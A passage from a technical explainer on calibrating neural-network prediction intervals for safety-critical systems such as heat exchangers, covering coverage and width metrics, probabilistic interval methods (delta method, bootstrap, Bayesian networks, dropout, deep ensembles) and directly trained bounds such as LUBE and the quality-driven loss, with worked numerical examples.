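# Calibration of neural-network prediction intervals in models of safety-critical dynamical systems

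## What a prediction interval states and how it is checked

A prediction interval is the range between a lower and an upper bound that should contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 90%. A neural network that models a machine, a vehicle or an industrial plant can output such an interval at every time step, along with its single best estimate (the point prediction). The intervals are calibrated if the share of observations that fall inside them matches the stated probability. Calibration matters most in safety-critical systems, where relying on a wrong bound can lead to damaged equipment or injuries.

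Building a mathematical model of a system from measurements is called system identification (STADIUS's *Database for the Identification of Systems*, a collection of experimental records at KU Leuven). *Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to Lotfi Zadeh in the late 1950s and surveys the deep networks that engineers now use for this.

### An example, and the need for bounds

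In a heat exchanger, steam heats water as it flows through a tube, and the operator wants to know how hot the water will be at the outlet. Faster flow gives the water less time to warm up, so the outlet temperature falls, though with a delay and not in simple proportion. An engineer who has no physical equations for this can record the flow u(k) and the outlet temperature y(k) at regular instants k, and train a network g to predict the next temperature from the recent past:

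ŷ(k) = g( u(k − d), …, u(k − d − n), y(k − 1), …, y(k − m); θ )

Here ŷ(k) is the point prediction, d is the delay before a change in flow appears at the outlet, n and m set how many past values the network receives, and θ denotes the network's weights. Ferah and Kumbasar (2026) use this form in *Beyond Prediction* for four benchmark systems, including a heat exchanger. The software project *nonlinear model identification* divides such a record in the usual way, using the first 3,000 readings to fit the model and the remaining 1,000 to validate it.

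A point prediction is not enough when a system must not cross a limit. Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing*, used a network in simulation to control the power of a laser moving over steel and keep the peak surface temperature between 760 and 800 K. At a sharp reversal of the laser's path, a situation missing from the first training set, the network's prediction was 91 K too low. Training on paths with corners reduced that error to 1.4 K. To allow for the remaining error, they also set the controller's limit 13 K below the real one, and the temperature then stayed under 800 K on every path they tested. This margin takes up about a third of the permitted 40 K window.

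Safety monitors need bounds for a similar reason. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed an alert for pilots testing aircraft with partly unknown dynamics. The alert should sound 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the user chooses the fraction of dangerous flights on which it may fail to do so. In simulated flights, the observed failure rate stayed below the chosen one. Without a stated error rate, a pilot cannot easily decide how far to rely on an alert.

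### The statement behind the interval

Write L(k) and U(k) for the two bounds at instant k. The interval then stands for the statement

P{ L(k) ≤ y(k) ≤ U(k) } ≥ c

where c is the nominal coverage, 0.90 in the examples here, and 1 − c is the miss rate. (Readers of the literature should check the notation, because some papers write α for the coverage and others for the miss rate.)

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, model an observation as y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function, x the input and ε random noise. A confidence interval should contain f(x), while a prediction interval should contain y, which includes the noise. Suppose an engineer takes 100 independent readings of the outlet temperature at one fixed flow, and the noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The 90% confidence interval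 for the true mean temperature is ±0.08 °C around the average of the readings. The 90% prediction interval for the next reading is ±0.83 °C, and more readings could not narrow it below ±0.82 °C. If an operator used the confidence interval to predict the next reading, it would be about ten times too narrow.

The same example separates the two kinds of uncertainty that a prediction interval has to allow for. Noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty, stays however much the engineer measures. Ignorance about the model, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from having fitted the network to limited data, and it shrinks as relevant data accumulate. If the two are independent, their variances add:

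σ²(total) = σ²(noise) + σ²(model)

A prediction interval that leaves out either noise or model error covers too few observations. For example, if the two errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 0.5 °C for noise and 0.3 °C for model error, the total standard deviation is 0.58 °C and the correct 90% interval is ±0.96 °C. An interval that allows only for the noise is ±0.82 °C and covers about 84% of the observations.

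More data do not always remove uncertainty about the model, because the chosen family of models may not contain the true system. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, call this structural model error and consider it often unavoidable in nonlinear problems. Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system whose restoring force is not proportional to its displacement. Under strong excitation, the nonlinear part of its response was more than 100 times the measurement noise. A linear model fitted there, with interval widths based on the measurement noise, would give bounds that were far too narrow. Schoukens and Ljung see no reliable theoretical uncertainty bounds for linear models of nonlinear systems, and they advise estimating the spread from repeated experiments with different input signals.

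### One step ahead or in simulation

The size of the errors also depends on how the engineer runs the model. In one-step-ahead prediction the network receives the measured temperatures up to the previous instant. In simulation mode, which *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) also calls free-run, it receives its own earlier predictions in their place. For a network that uses two past temperatures, and leaving out the flow inputs, the recursion that Pillonetto and colleagues describe runs as follows:

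ŷ(1) = g( y(0), y(−1) )
ŷ(2) = g( ŷ(1), y(0) )
ŷ(3) = g( ŷ(2), ŷ(1) )

From the third step on, the calculation uses no measured temperatures, and the error in each prediction carries into the next input. Predictions can diverge even when the one-step model is stable.

Good one-step results are therefore weak evidence about simulation. Schoukens and Ljung point out that even a very simple linear model often predicts well one step ahead if the sampling is fast enough, and that a good prediction model can fail completely as a simulator. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) reports a mean squared error of 0.000058 for a standard nonlinear model one step ahead, and 0.0010 for the same model in simulation. The simulation value is 17 times as large, so the root-mean-square error is about four times as large. If the error distribution has the same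 shape in both cases, an interval must also be about four times as wide to keep the same coverage.

A 90% interval means little unless the reader knows whether the model was run in one-step prediction or simulation mode. Ferah and Kumbasar train and test in simulation mode, where the model is given the inputs but only the first output. A controller that plans several steps ahead falls between the two modes. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026), a paper on building energy control, sets a separate safety margin for each step of the plan because errors build up along it.

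### Checking the intervals on a record

To check the intervals, an engineer runs the model on a test record that played no part in training and counts the hits, meaning the observations that fall inside their intervals. For a record of N readings,

PICP = (number of hits) / N

mean width = (1/N) Σ [ U(k) − L(k) ]

PINAW = (mean width) / (largest observation − smallest observation)

Engineers call observed coverage the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP), although it is a frequency in one record and only an estimate of the probability. The prediction interval normalised average width (PINAW) has no unit, so interval widths for a temperature can be compared with those for a force or a speed.

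Here is an invented record of ten outlet temperatures in °C, with 90% intervals:

| Reading | Lower bound | Upper bound | Observed | Width | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 3 | 61.9 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 2.0 | yes |
| 4 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 5 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 2.2 | no |
| 6 | 64.8 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 2.4 | yes |
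| 7 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 2.4 | yes |
| 8 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 2.0 | yes |
| 9 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 2.0 | no |
| 10 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 62.7 | 2.0 | yes |

Eight of the ten observations fall inside their intervals, so PICP = 8/10 = 0.80. The interval widths add up to 21.0 °C, which gives a mean width of 2.1 °C. The observations run from 62.0 to 67.0 °C, a range of 5.0 °C, so PINAW = 2.1/5.0 = 0.42.

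An observed coverage of 0.80 against a nominal 0.90 is under-coverage. However, calibrated intervals with independent misses would also cover eight or fewer of ten readings about a quarter of the time. The count also does not reflect the size of each miss. Reading 5 lies 0.1 °C outside its interval and reading 9 lies 0.9 °C outside, a difference that may matter a good deal to the plant's operators.

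PINAW is sensitive to outliers because the range it divides by depends on the two most extreme readings. If a faulty sensor had shown 72.0 °C at reading 7, the range would have been 10.0 °C and PINAW would have dropped to 0.21 with every interval unchanged. It is safest to compare PINAW values only between methods tested on the same record.

The opposite fault, over-coverage, occurs when the intervals contain more observations than the stated share. The inequality in the definition allows this, but the intervals are wider than they need to be, and in the laser example they take up more of the temperature window. Like under-coverage, over-coverage can come from wrong assumptions. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), a statistical comparison of interval methods, includes small problems that violate the assumptions behind the classical intervals for linear regression.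 In those problems, the classical intervals covered too much and were much wider than the alternatives.

PICP cannot rank methods by itself. In the extreme case of over-coverage, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity contains every observation, so its PICP is 1 on any record, but it gives the operator no information. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) makes the same point with a model that always returns the full range of possible outputs, and uses average width as the simplest measure of whether an interval is informative.

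Coverage that exactly matches the nominal value does not guarantee useful intervals either. Sluijterman and colleagues imagine a weather forecaster who gives a single temperature, always wrong, on three days of each month and an interval from −100 to 100 °C on the other days. In a 30-day month his coverage is exactly 90%, but the mean width of his intervals is 180 °C. Evaluations therefore report coverage and width together or combine them in one score. Examples are the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which multiplies normalised width by a penalty for under-coverage, and the interval score, which adds a penalty to the width based on how far each miss falls outside the interval.

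### Average and pointwise coverage

The forecaster also shows that coverage can be right over a month and wrong on every single day. Statisticians distinguish two properties here. Average coverage, or marginal coverage, means that the probability of a hit is c over the whole mix of conditions that the system meets. Pointwise coverage, or conditional coverage, is the stronger property:

P{ L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x) | x } = c for every x

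In a dynamical system, x is the operating condition, here the recent inputs and outputs. Strictly, the probability in both definitions is also taken over the training data and the randomness in training, such as the starting weights, because a second training run would give somewhat different intervals.

Suppose the heat exchanger has two operating regimes, low flow and high flow, and that the 90% intervals cover 99% of the observations at low flow and 81% at high flow. If the two regimes are equally common,

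average coverage = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.90

On average, these 90% intervals are perfectly calibrated. But in 200 readings, half from each regime, the engineer should expect one miss at low flow and 19 at high flow. If the plant also runs close to a limit at high flow, nearly all the misses occur where they do the most harm. The average also depends on how much time the plant spends in each regime. If it starts to spend 80% of its time at high flow, average coverage drops to 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.846, even though the network and the behaviour of each regime are unchanged.

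Uneven coverage of this kind arises easily. Schoukens and Ljung give a small example in which an unmeasured disturbance w enters a system before a squaring operation, and measurement noise v enters after it:

y = (u + w)² + v = u² + 2uw + w² + v

The term 2uw grows with the input u, so the output scatters more at high input than at low. An interval of constant width that has the right coverage on average will therefore be too wide at low input and too narrow at high input. Counting hits separately in each regime would reveal this, though each count would rest on fewer readings. Sluijterman and colleagues grant that average coverage is good enough for some purposes, and Ferah and Kumbasar set it as the target for their networks. But when a safety limit matters in only one regime, the interval needs the right coverage in that regime.

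### Where the coverage is supposed to come from

Researchers take four approaches to making the stated coverage true. The first assumes a probability model for the noise and the network's weights, and derives the interval from the resulting distribution. The second trains the bounds directly, with a loss function that penalises misses and excess width, which Ferah and Kumbasar do without assuming any distribution. The third, conformal prediction, sets the width from a quantile of the model's errors on a held-out calibration set. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) uses it to put 90% intervals around the trajectories of a noisy controlled system. The fourth, guaranteed enclosure, assumes a limit on the disturbances and computes bounds that contain every output compatible with that limit. Advocates of these approaches disagree about which score should rank intervals,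 how much one test record can prove, whether coverage holds under time dependence and feedback, and how well intervals trained without probabilistic assumptions perform in engineering tests.

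## Deriving intervals from a probability model

In *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics*, a review covering structures such as bridges, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2024) describe the probabilistic approach as the current mainstream.

### What a full distribution offers

In the earlier example, standard deviations of 0.5 °C for noise and 0.3 °C for model error gave a 90% interval of ±0.96 °C. The same normal distribution gives a 50% interval of ±0.39 °C and a 99% interval of ±1.50 °C. It also gives the probability of crossing a limit, which a 90% interval alone does not. If the network predicts 64.1 °C and the water must stay below 65.5 °C, the probability of a reading above the limit is 0.8%, and the operator can multiply this by the cost of the damage to get the expected cost.

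Separating noise from model error also helps in deciding what to improve. A perfect model would narrow the 90% interval to ±0.82 °C, while a sensor with half the noise would narrow it to ±0.64 °C, so here the better sensor would help more than a longer training record.

State estimation also requires variances. A Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a system through noisy measurements, weights the model's prediction and the sensor reading by the inverse of their variances. If the sensor reads 65.0 °C when the model predicts 64.1 °C, the filter estimates the true temperature as 64.3 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.26 °C. Controllers can use the same information. *Local Sensitivity Analysis for Kernel-Regularized ARX Predictors in Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) carries the uncertainty in a linear model's parameters into the multi-step predictions that a controller uses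 to plan.

### The Gaussian interval and how it fails

Most of the methods below end in the same formula:

μ(x) ± z σ(x)

For a Gaussian predictive distribution, the interval is μ(x) ± zσ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted mean, σ(x) is the total standard deviation, and z is 1.645 for 90% nominal coverage and 2.576 for 99%. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate σ. If the estimate is 10% too small, the 90% interval extends only 1.645 × 0.9 = 1.48 true standard deviations to each side, and coverage falls to about 86%.

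| Estimated σ / true σ | Coverage of the 90% interval | Coverage of the 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 98% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1.1 | 93% | 99.5% |

Misses increase by a larger proportion at the high levels, even though these levels look safer in this table. An estimate 10% too small raises the misses by about 40% at the 90% level and doubles them at the 99% level.

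The shape of the error distribution also matters. Suppose the outlet temperature sometimes overshoots the prediction by a lot but never falls far below it, so that the error follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, with standard deviation σ and minimum −σ. The Gaussian 90% interval with the correct σ extends down to −1.645σ, so no errors fall below it. The miss rate above is e^(−2.645), or 7.1%, where the Gaussian model predicts 5%. Total coverage is 92.9%, above the nominal 90%, but if overheating is the concern, dangerous misses are over 40% more frequent than the Gaussian model predicts. At the 99% level, the miss rate above is 2.8% instead of 0.5%. The correct 90% interval with equal tails runs from −0.95σ to +2.00σ and is narrower than the Gaussian one.

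### The delta method

*Cubature-based uncertainty estimation for nonlinear regression models* (2024) calls linearisation the standard method for approximating the prediction uncertainty of nonlinear models. For neural networks this is the delta method. After training, the engineer computes h(x), the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The same derivatives at each training input form the rows of a matrix J. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2020), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, give the interval as

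μ(x) ± z σ̂ √(1 + S(x)), with S(x) = h(x)ᵀ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ h(x)

where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The 1 under the root stands for noise and S(x) for model error. S(x) is large when the prediction depends on combinations of weights that the training data hardly constrained. With σ̂ = 0.5 °C and S(x) = 0.36, the half-width is the ±0.96 °C of the example above.

The coverage depends on the noise being normal with constant variance, the network being able to represent the true system, and the trained weights being close enough to the correct ones for a linear approximation to hold. The method is also hard to use with large networks. A network with 10,000 weights needs a matrix of 100 million entries, and overfitting makes that matrix nearly impossible to invert. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues say that deep-learning researchers seldom use the method because of these difficulties.

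### Mean-variance estimation

A network can also output the variance itself. In mean-variance estimation, which Nix and Weigend proposed in 1994, it has two outputs, μ(x) and σ²(x), and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution:

loss = Σ [ ½ log σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / (2σ²(xᵢ)) ]

In the Gaussian loss log σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²), the first term penalises a large σ and the second a small one. For a reading 0.5 °C from the predicted mean, the loss is 0.61 at σ = 0.25 °C, −0.19 at σ = 0.5 °C and 0.13 at σ = 1 °C. The resulting interval, μ(x) ± z σ(x), can widen where the plant is noisier. Its coverage depends on the errors being normal at every x and on the predicted mean being right, because the formula has no term for model error.

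However, training often fails. In *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) trained a network on 1,000 points from a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. The network did not learn the wave, even with longer training, although a similar network trained on squared error learned it well. Where the first predictions are poor, raising σ lowers the loss, and the large σ then reduces the influence of those readings on training. Keeping σ fixed during a warm-up period, while the network learned the mean, solved the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) instead change the loss, multiplying each reading's contribution by a power of its estimated variance.

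The opposite failure, underestimating the variance, is worse for safety. A large network can fit every training point exactly, noise included, so the residuals are zero and the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks towards zero. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that many existing training methods work well if the variance is rescaled afterwards using held-out data, but that without such data the variances shrink to almost zero. Their method trains the mean first, freezes it, and then uses held-out data to fit the variance from the network's intermediate layers. It did at least as well as networks that learn the mean and variance together. Reliable coverage therefore depends partly on data outside the training set, even when the intervals come from a probability model.

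### The bootstrap

The bootstrap supplies the missing model error by training many networks on altered copies of the data. In 1996 Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw a new training set of the original size, with replacement. About 37% of the readings do not appear in it.
2. Train a network on it, and stop when the error on the left-out readings begins to rise.
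3. Repeat 20 to 50 times. The average output is m(x), and the variance of the outputs estimates the model error.
4. For each reading, take the residual from the networks that never trained on it, subtract the model error from its square, and fit a noise variance to the results.

The interval is m(x) ± t s(x), where s² is the sum of the two variances and t comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

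Heskes tested this on an artificial problem with 50 training points, 25 networks and a nominal coverage of 68%. The intervals contained 65% of 1,000 test points. A simpler procedure, which ignored model error and used training residuals, reached 58%. Heskes attributes most of the difference to the left-out residuals.

These intervals depend on the assumptions that noise is roughly normal, readings are independent and networks are right on average. Heskes regards the last assumption as the weak point, because networks tend to smooth over sharp peaks, and expects that assumption to make the intervals for the mean too narrow. *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (2022) instead warns that bootstrap intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Both can be true of different problems, so it is hard to know in advance whether the intervals will be too narrow or too wide. The independence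 assumption is a more basic problem for a plant, where each reading depends on the one before.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one best set. The engineer chooses a prior distribution p(θ), and the training data D turn it into a posterior p(θ | D). The distribution of a new observation averages over all weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

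The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile of the predictive distribution to its 95% quantile. Its coverage depends on the prior, the noise model and the accuracy of the computation. Even an exact computation gives a credible interval, which contains 90% of the probability given the prior. If the prior is wrong, the share of observed outcomes that fall inside the interval can differ from 90%.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic network. One common shortcut is the Laplace approximation, which *Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets out in its linearised form. The engineer finds the most probable weights, replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around them, and fits a normal distribution whose covariance Σ comes from the curvature of the training loss. The interval becomes

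μ(x) ± z √( σ²(noise) + h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x) )

With constant noise and a normal prior on the weights, Σ = (JᵀJ/σ²(noise) + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and λ is the inverse of the prior variance. Setting λ to zero recovers the delta method. A positive λ makes the matrix in parentheses invertible, but the prior then determines the interval's width where data are scarce.

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) reports that running the original network with weights drawn from the Laplace approximation leads to severe underfitting, which the linearised network avoids.

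### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step to prevent overfitting. In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 as an approximation to a Bayesian network, the units keep switching off at prediction time. The engineer runs the same input through the network T times and gets T different outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T with mean ȳ. The interval is

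ȳ ± z √( σ²(noise) + (1/T) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)² )

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. However, its intervals have the correct coverage only if the scatter from switching units off happens to match the real uncertainty about the model, and the dropout rate largely sets that scatter. Suppose a single unit contributes 1 °C to the prediction, and its output is scaled up to keep the average unchanged when it is sometimes switched off. If the unit stays on 90% of the time, the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.33 °C. If it stays on half the time, the standard deviation is 1 °C. Both figures are the same whether the training record had a thousand readings or a million. In simulations by Calvo-Pardo and colleagues, dropout intervals had the correct coverage only at particular dropout rates.

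### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M mean-variance networks that train on the same data from different random starting weights and in a different order. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the interval as

μ̄(x) ± z √( (1/M) Σ σᵢ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ(x) − μ̄(x))² )

where μ̄ is the average of the predicted means. Suppose five networks predict 63.7, 63.9, 64.1, 64.3 and 64.5 °C, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The average noise variance is 0.25 and the variance of the means is 0.08, so the 90% interval is 64.1 ± 0.94 °C. If all five had predicted 64.1 °C, it would have been ±0.82 °C.

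Agreement between the networks thus counts as evidence that they are right, which is the assumption to watch. All members saw the same noisy readings, and an accident in those readings pushes them all in the same direction. The variance of the ensemble average is

σ²(data) + σ²(training) / M

where the first term comes from the particular data sample and the second from randomness in training. More members reduce only the second term, and the disagreement between members does not reveal the first. To estimate it, Sluijterman and colleagues go back to a late stage of each network's training, simulate new readings from the network's own predicted distribution, and repeat the remaining training on those. The difference between the original and the retrained network shows how far the accidents of one data set can move a prediction. This costs less than training a second ensemble and improved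 the intervals in their experiments.

### What engineers use now

*Comprehensive Review of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances* (Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2011) compares the delta, Bayesian, bootstrap and mean-variance methods in 12 case studies. The delta and Bayesian methods gave the best and most repeatable intervals, and the other two needed the least computation. That ranking dates from when networks were much smaller. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (Adams and Venturi, 2026) lists variational inference (which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior), Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and deep ensembles as the established methods. These methods reuse parts of the older ones. The members of deep ensembles are mean-variance networks, and the linearised Laplace approximation is a delta method with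 a prior.

*Spectrum and Physics-Informed Neural Networks (SaPINNs) for Input-State-Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Systems* (2025) uses deep ensembles for structures under natural hazards such as earthquakes, because Bayesian and dropout versions often perform poorly with large networks and long time spans, and can miss cases where several quite different explanations fit the data.

None of these formulas alone handles a model in simulation mode, where the uncertain output becomes the next input. Adams and Venturi linearise the network in its inputs and its weights together and carry both uncertainties forward. They also track the covariance between the two, because the same weight error affects every step. Suppose 90% of each temperature error carries into the next step, and wrong weights add an unknown constant error δ at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Starting from a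 known temperature, the errors are δ, 1.9δ and 2.71δ, so the standard deviation after three steps is 0.27 °C. Treating the weight error as independent at each step would give 0.16 °C, and a nominal 90% interval calculated from that value would cover the error only about 66% of the time.

In Adams and Venturi's experiments on two chaotic systems, a single normal distribution became unstable over long runs, while a version with many resampled particles stayed stable. Adams and Venturi leave out observation noise, so an engineer would have to add it to obtain a prediction interval.

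### Are the distributions chosen for convenience?

Critics object that little about a real plant justifies assuming these distributions. *Prediction intervals for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions* (2022) calls the delta and mean-variance methods overly restrictive because they assume normal errors, and says that Bayesian inference needs a detailed model of the sources of uncertainty. Defenders such as Sluijterman and colleagues partly concede this. They call normal noise a very standard assumption and justify normal model error by results for simple models with unlimited data. The Bayesian prior on the network's weights is even harder to defend, because no engineer has a real opinion about the value of one weight among thousands.

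However, an engineer can test a stated assumption and replace it. In the skewed example, about 71 of 1,000 test readings would fall above their 90% intervals and none below, whereas the normal model predicts 50 on each side. The engineer could then switch to a skewed distribution, or to Student's t if large errors occur on both sides. Priors can also be improved. The software library *laplax* (2025) includes a method whose prior describes the function that the network computes, which an engineer can judge more easily than the weights. The engineer can also use held-out data to rescale the finished interval, whatever method produced it.

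This reply is convincing for noise, because every residual provides evidence about it. It is weaker for the prior, which has the most influence where the record has few readings to test it against.

### A network that reached its nominal levels

When the noise model fits, likelihood training can deliver the stated coverage. Crossley and Baker (2026), in *A likelihood-based framework for simultaneously learning both noise and growth dynamics*, modelled a population u that grows at a rate depending on its own density. One network represents the population over time and a second the unknown growth law. The noise has standard deviation

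σ(u) = σ₀ |u|^α

and training estimates σ₀ and α along with the networks. With α = 0 the noise is constant, and with α = 1 it is proportional to the population. The loss combines the Gaussian likelihood with penalties for violating the growth equation and for negative populations.

Crossley and Baker simulated three growth laws, one with constant noise, one with proportional noise, and one with noise in between. For each law, they made ten records of 26 time points and trained ten networks on each record from different starting weights. In all three cases, close to 68% of the observations fell within one predicted standard deviation and close to 95% within two, although the loss contained no coverage target. These networks estimated the noise jointly with the dynamics. When Crossley and Baker instead trained on squared error first and fitted the noise to the residuals afterwards, the estimated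 noise deviated systematically from the true pattern.

The test was favourable because the simulated noise came from the same family that the network assumes. The one departure, setting negative populations to zero, made the noise lopsided near zero and biased the estimate of α. The time points were also split at random, so the held-out readings lie between training readings and do not test a forecast beyond the record.

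Crossley and Baker then applied the method to coral regrowth at two sites on the Great Barrier Reef and estimated α at about 1.56 and 1.78. Each site had a single series without repeated measurements, and Crossley and Baker note that one can hardly distinguish noise patterns with such data. They did not report coverage for these sites.

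## Training a network to output the bounds

An engineer who distrusts the distributions in the last section can instead train a network to output the bounds directly. The network has two outputs, the lower bound L(x) and the upper bound U(x), and the loss depends on where the observations fall relative to them.

### The case for training on coverage and width

Users judge intervals by coverage and width, so advocates of this approach train the network on those two quantities. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, treat it as self-evident that intervals should be as narrow as possible while containing the stated share of the data. Ferah and Kumbasar add that choosing a distribution in advance can make the model less flexible and perhaps less accurate on new data.

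For the skewed errors of the last section, which are exponential with standard deviation σ, the Gaussian 90% interval is 3.29σ wide and the correct interval with equal tails is 2.94σ wide. The narrowest interval that contains 90% of the errors runs from −σ to +1.30σ and is 2.30σ wide. In principle, a network trained on coverage and width can find this interval without anyone having to identify the distribution.

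However, the narrowest interval is not always the one the operator needs. In this example, all the readings it misses are too high, so 10% of readings lie above the upper bound, compared with 5% for an interval with equal tails. If the danger is overheating, the narrower interval is not worth the extra misses above the bound. A network that outputs only the bounds also omits the rest of the distribution, so the engineer cannot use it to find the probability of crossing a given limit.

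### LUBE

The first method of this kind was lower upper bound estimation (LUBE), which Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, proposed because the older methods needed restrictive assumptions and a lot of computation. The two outputs share all their hidden layers. As *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* (2019) points out, the bounds therefore differ only through the weights and biases of the last layer. Training minimises the coverage width-based criterion:

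CWC = PINAW × [ 1 + γ e^(−η(PICP − c)) ]

γ is 1 if observed coverage is below nominal and 0 otherwise, and η sets how severe the penalty is. The invented record of ten outlet temperatures had PINAW = 0.42 and PICP = 0.80. With c = 0.90 and η = 50, its CWC is 0.42 × (1 + e⁵), or about 63. If the upper bound at reading 5 were 0.1 °C higher, that reading would fall inside its interval, PICP would be 0.90, and CWC would drop to 0.42.

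These jumps rule out training by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The hit count stays constant under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so between jumps only the width has a slope, and following that slope always narrows the intervals. Khosravi and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as the search goes on. Later users tried genetic algorithms, particle swarms and other gradient-free searches, and applied LUBE to wind power, electrical load and scale deposits in oil and gas equipment.

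Multiplying width by the penalty also creates a false optimum. If every interval has zero width, CWC is zero whatever the coverage, and Pearce and colleagues found that networks occasionally converged to this solution. Researchers also dispute whether CWC is suitable for comparing finished intervals.

### The quality-driven loss

Pearce and colleagues replaced the product with a sum, the quality-driven loss:

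loss = (mean width of the intervals that contain their observation) + λ · n / (c(1 − c)) · max(0, c − PICP)²

where n is the number of readings in a training batch and λ sets the weight of coverage against width. The first term leaves out misses, because narrowing an interval that has already missed its observation achieves nothing.

The second term comes from a likelihood. If each reading is a hit with probability c, independently of the others, the number of hits in a batch of n readings is binomial with mean nc and variance nc(1 − c). For batches of more than about 50 readings, a normal distribution approximates this well, and its negative log-likelihood is proportional to n(c − PICP)²/(c(1 − c)). Pearce and colleagues then remove the penalty for coverage above c. Because of the factor n, the penalty for the same shortfall is four times as large in a batch four times as large, where the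 shortfall is less likely to be due to chance.

Pearce and colleagues concede that neighbouring points may not be independent, and rely on drawing each batch at random to address this. Random sampling is harder for a dynamical model trained in simulation mode, because the engineer has to keep whole stretches of the record together. Several consecutive points may then fall outside the predicted interval.

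To make gradients usable, they replace the yes-or-no hit by a smooth one:

hit(soft) = S( s(y − L) ) × S( s(U − y) ), with S(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

They set s = 160 for outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A reading 0.01 inside the upper bound counts as 0.83 of a hit and a reading 0.01 outside as 0.17, so a small shift in the bound changes the loss only slightly. Only the coverage term uses this soft count; in the width term, a reading still counts fully or not at all.

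The smoothing has its own difficulties. In *Tube Loss*, Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2024) found that the accuracy of the bounds depended heavily on s. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026), a paper on networks that can also decline to predict, reports that when training with a similar loss began with the coverage penalty switched off, the upper bound fell below the lower one in a noticeable fraction of runs and stayed there.

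The loss also reaches its minimum below the nominal coverage. The squared penalty has zero slope where PICP equals c, but the width term does not, so slightly reducing coverage from that point always lowers the loss. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, batches of 100 readings, c = 0.90 and λ = 0.1, the minimum is at about 87% coverage. A larger λ brings it closer to 90%. In practice, training can also produce coverage that is too high. In one test by Anand and colleagues, intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained 98% of the observations.

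A single network trained this way allows for noise but not for model error. Pearce and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one adjustable weight and is trained only on data at x = 1, where the correct upper bound is 0.9. At x = 2 it outputs 1.8, although it has no training data there. They therefore train several networks from different starting weights, average each bound across the networks, and move the average outwards by 1.96 standard deviations of the individual values. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so the method still relies partly on a distributional assumption.

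Pearce and colleagues compared quality-driven ensembles with deep ensembles on ten standard data sets, using five networks per ensemble and a nominal coverage of 95%. On the eight data sets where they compared widths, the quality-driven intervals were 11.6% narrower on average, or about 7% without one data set where the reduction was 43%. Part of the gain came from removing over-coverage, since the deep ensembles covered 98% or 99% on three of the data sets. Both methods fell short of 95% on three other data sets, though the quality-driven ensembles came closer. The quality-driven ensembles needed two to ten times as many passes through the training data as the deep ensembles.

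### Pinball loss

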